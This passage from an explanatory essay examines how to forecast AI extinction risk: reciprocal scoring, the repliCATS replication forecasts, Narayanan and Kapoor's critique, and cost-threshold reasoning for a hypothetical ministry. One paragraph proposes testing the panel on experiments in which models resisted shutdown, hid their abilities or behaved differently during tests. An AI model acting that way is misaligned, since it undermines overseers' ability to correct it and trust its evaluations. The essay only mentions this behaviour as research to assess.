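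That number depends heavily on the set-up. It is large mostly because of luck, since the two forecasters face different events and few of the events are rare. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks by testing people on enough rare events, such as dam failures or airline bankruptcies, but they would still have to assume that skill at forecasting those events carries over to AI.

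### Paying people to predict other forecasters

On long-run questions, the 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes and tests this method. The organisers divide skilled people into two groups that can't communicate, and each person earns more the closer their forecast comes to the other group's median.

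If everyone expects the others to work hard and aim for the truth, the best way to win is to do the same. But this isn't the only stable outcome. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all write zero without doing any research, and none of them would gain by changing their answer. But if the other two know that one of them always does the research, they have to do it too to match her.

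The main experiment used ten questions that resolved within the month, on topics such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people to one of three kinds of prize, and recruited 17 superforecasters separately. The scores below are in standard deviations, and lower is better.

| Group | What won a prize | Median error score |
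|---|---|---|
| Control | A random draw | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | Being close to the outcome | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Being close to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | Being close to the outcome | −0.87 |

People scored on how well they predicted the superforecasters' forecasts (reciprocal scoring) were as accurate as people scored against actual outcomes (ordinary scoring), and both groups were more accurate than the control group. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring on a second measure, which also scored the ranges people gave.

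The result is promising, but the design made the task easier than it would be for AI risk. People were trying to match the answers of superforecasters, who were themselves competing to predict real outcomes. On a question about 2100, the two groups would be predicting each other's answers, and neither would ever be scored against the actual outcome.

A second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how far each of 13 policies would reduce that number. Their prizes depended on matching the other team. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and about 379,000 people died. They expected about 110,000 deaths in 2021, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.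 Other projections from 2020 were similar, so the payment rule probably didn't cause these errors, but it also gave the forecasters no reason to correct them.

The central objection to the method is that if both groups share a mistake, a person who notices it loses money by saying so. Karger and colleagues reply that skilled forecasters have shown little consistent bias in past tournaments, but skilled forecasters' later record on AI progress weakens this reply. After the COVID study, seven of the 19 people who completed a survey admitted sometimes reporting something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only about 15%.

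Whether someone should use private knowledge can also depend on how likely the other team is to discover it. Suppose the ministry's engineer knows about the monitoring fault and thinks each person on the other team has a 10% chance of finding out. If that team has 50 people, someone almost certainly will, so the engineer should use the information. If it has only six, there is a 53% chance that nobody will, and the engineer may do better by ignoring the fault.

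Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method assumes more work brings people closer to the truth, which they doubt for AI extinction because there is so little evidence to find. They also point out that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public. Anyone who has to guess what the next panel will say can start from those figures and adjust them slightly. Estimates might then converge over the years even if no one has learned more about the risk.

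The ministry could use the method more modestly, to test whether the panel's sceptics and its worried members understand each other. Karger and colleagues mention a version, devised for disputes about China, in which forecasters predict what each of several schools of thought will say. On the panel, sceptics could win a small prize for predicting the worried members' median on each premise, and worried members could win one for predicting the sceptics' median. The answers would be available the same day.

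### A rehearsal on scientific findings

Another way to check a method is to use it on similar claims whose answers will be known later. The largest such project, repliCATS at the University of Melbourne, asked groups whether published social science findings would *replicate*. A finding replicates if a study with new data again finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

*Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which members of small groups read a paper, then used the IDEA protocol to estimate the probability that its main claim would replicate. In workshops, the groups took less than half an hour per claim on average. They judged 3,000 claims in 18 months as part of SCORE, a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Other teams then repeated some of the studies.

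The table shows how often the estimates were on the correct side of 50%.

| Test | Claims with known answers | repliCATS | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2019 | 25 | 84% | 61–86% in earlier studies using surveys or prediction markets |
| COVID-19 preprints | 29 | 61% (experienced researchers), 69% (beginners) | 66% for answering "yes" every time |
| Main study | 37 | 68% (range 59–78%) | 73% (range 68–76%) for a prediction market |

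The pilot result probably overstates how well the method performs. Fraser and colleagues warned that some participants may already have known how the replications turned out, and most participants were psychologists judging psychology papers. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail on the same pilot. Facilitators asked anyone who was sure of an outcome to stay out of the discussion, and the researchers dropped ten claims that had been in the news. Wintle and colleagues also found that people who gave a greater variety of reasons were more accurate.

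*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Nineteen of the 29 findings replicated, so someone who predicted that every finding would replicate would have been more accurate than the experienced researchers and almost as accurate as the beginners. The estimates were only weakly correlated with the outcomes. Discussion hardly helped. The beginners' individual accuracy rose from 68% to 69%, while the experienced group's fell from 64% to 61%.

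In the main study, reported in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, repliCATS ranked a finding that replicated above one that didn't about 76% of the time, which is clearly better than guessing and the same as the prediction market. But the range of 59% to 78% in the table is wide, probably because the project combined its estimates in so many ways. Its dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, includes results from 38 formulas, many of which are described in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. With 37 outcomes and that many formulas, one formula will look good by chance. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) gives success rates of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for the market, but these came from each project's best-performing metric.

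Members of a repliCATS group, like people judging an AI risk argument, have to weigh the evidence for a claim without being able to look up the answer, and few are experts in the exact subject.

Predicting replications is very different from judging AI risk arguments, though. A repliCATS group can see a paper's sample size and test result. Its members also know that about half of such findings replicate; in the SCORE programme, 49% of 164 papers did. Carlsmith's fifth premise has no test result and no such base rate. A group is also counted as right about a replication if its estimate is on the correct side of 50%, but nearly everyone on the ministry's panel is already below 50%, and they disagree about whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%.

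Accuracy may also drop as soon as a question concerns an unfamiliar setting. The preprint study cites an earlier project in which experts forecast the results of 22 tests of whether established theories would hold in a new setting. Surveys and markets were both right half the time, no better than chance. Applying knowledge of software, companies and governments to highly capable AI is a similar but much larger extrapolation.

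The ministry could narrow the gap by running its own rehearsal on AI research. Its panel might estimate whether the results of 40 published experiments, in which models resisted shutdown, hid their abilities or behaved differently during tests, would hold for a newer model. A laboratory could repeat the experiments on that model within months. The results would show whether the panel can judge evidence about the early steps of the argument and whether its discussions help, but would provide very little evidence about how well it judges the later steps.

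### Should governments use these probabilities at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI, however carefully a group produces them. They see three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction caused by AI has happened. The second is to derive it from a trusted model. This works for asteroids because astronomers know how often small ones hit the Earth and can extrapolate to large ones, but there is no such model of how technology and governments will develop. The third is personal judgment, the only option left for AI, and they regard the resulting numbers as guesses.

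Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is the 2022 tournament, which they consider the most careful exercise of its kind. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero. The written explanations contained speculation about what AI might do and hardly any quantitative models. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the groups that researchers survey.

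They add an argument about legitimacy. A government that restricts AI development burdens people and owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A panel's estimate of a 5% risk meets that standard only if the panel can explain how it reached the number. Officials may also not know how to interpret such estimates. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

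The usual reply is that a ministry can't avoid the question by refusing to write down a number. Suppose a monitoring programme costs $100 million and would cut the chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster by a tenth. It pays for itself if that chance is above 0.1%:

$100 million ÷ (0.1 × $1 trillion) = 0.1%

A minister who rejects the programme because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no one has said so. Words such as "negligible" also express a probability, and they are harder to challenge than a figure.

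Narayanan and Kapoor make judgments of this kind themselves. They write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and a reader commented that people who consider such forecasts unreliable can't be confident in this one either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader replied that policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately left aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk, because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to prove the case. That is a defensible view of the burden of proof, but it doesn't show that the true risk is low.

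Calculating a threshold can make some disagreements irrelevant to a decision. Carlsmith's probabilities for his first four premises, the last of which concerns a trillion dollars of damage, multiply to 14%. The superforecasters' final medians for the same premises multiply to about 10%. These figures are rough, but both are about a hundred times the threshold, so the monitoring programme would look worthwhile to both sides, even though their estimates of existential catastrophe are far apart.

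However, the threshold also depends on a guess about how much the programme would reduce the risk. If it cut the risk by a thousandth instead of a tenth, the threshold would be 10%, and the two sides might well disagree. The method also fails if someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, because then any probability above zero justifies any cost, reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor rightly reject.

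So the ministry needs estimates of what its policies would change. Comparing the panel's estimates of the risk if governments license AI developers and the risk if they don't could mislead it, because governments are more likely to introduce licences after something frightening has happened. The panel could therefore give a *higher* risk with licences even if every member thought they would help. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem in their COVID study by telling forecasters to assume that each policy took effect at once and that nothing else changed, and the ministry can word its questions the same way. It will also have to describe the world without the policy. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought this was hopeless for AI, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. If panel members disagree about how much of that work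 to expect, they will disagree about the policy's effect too.
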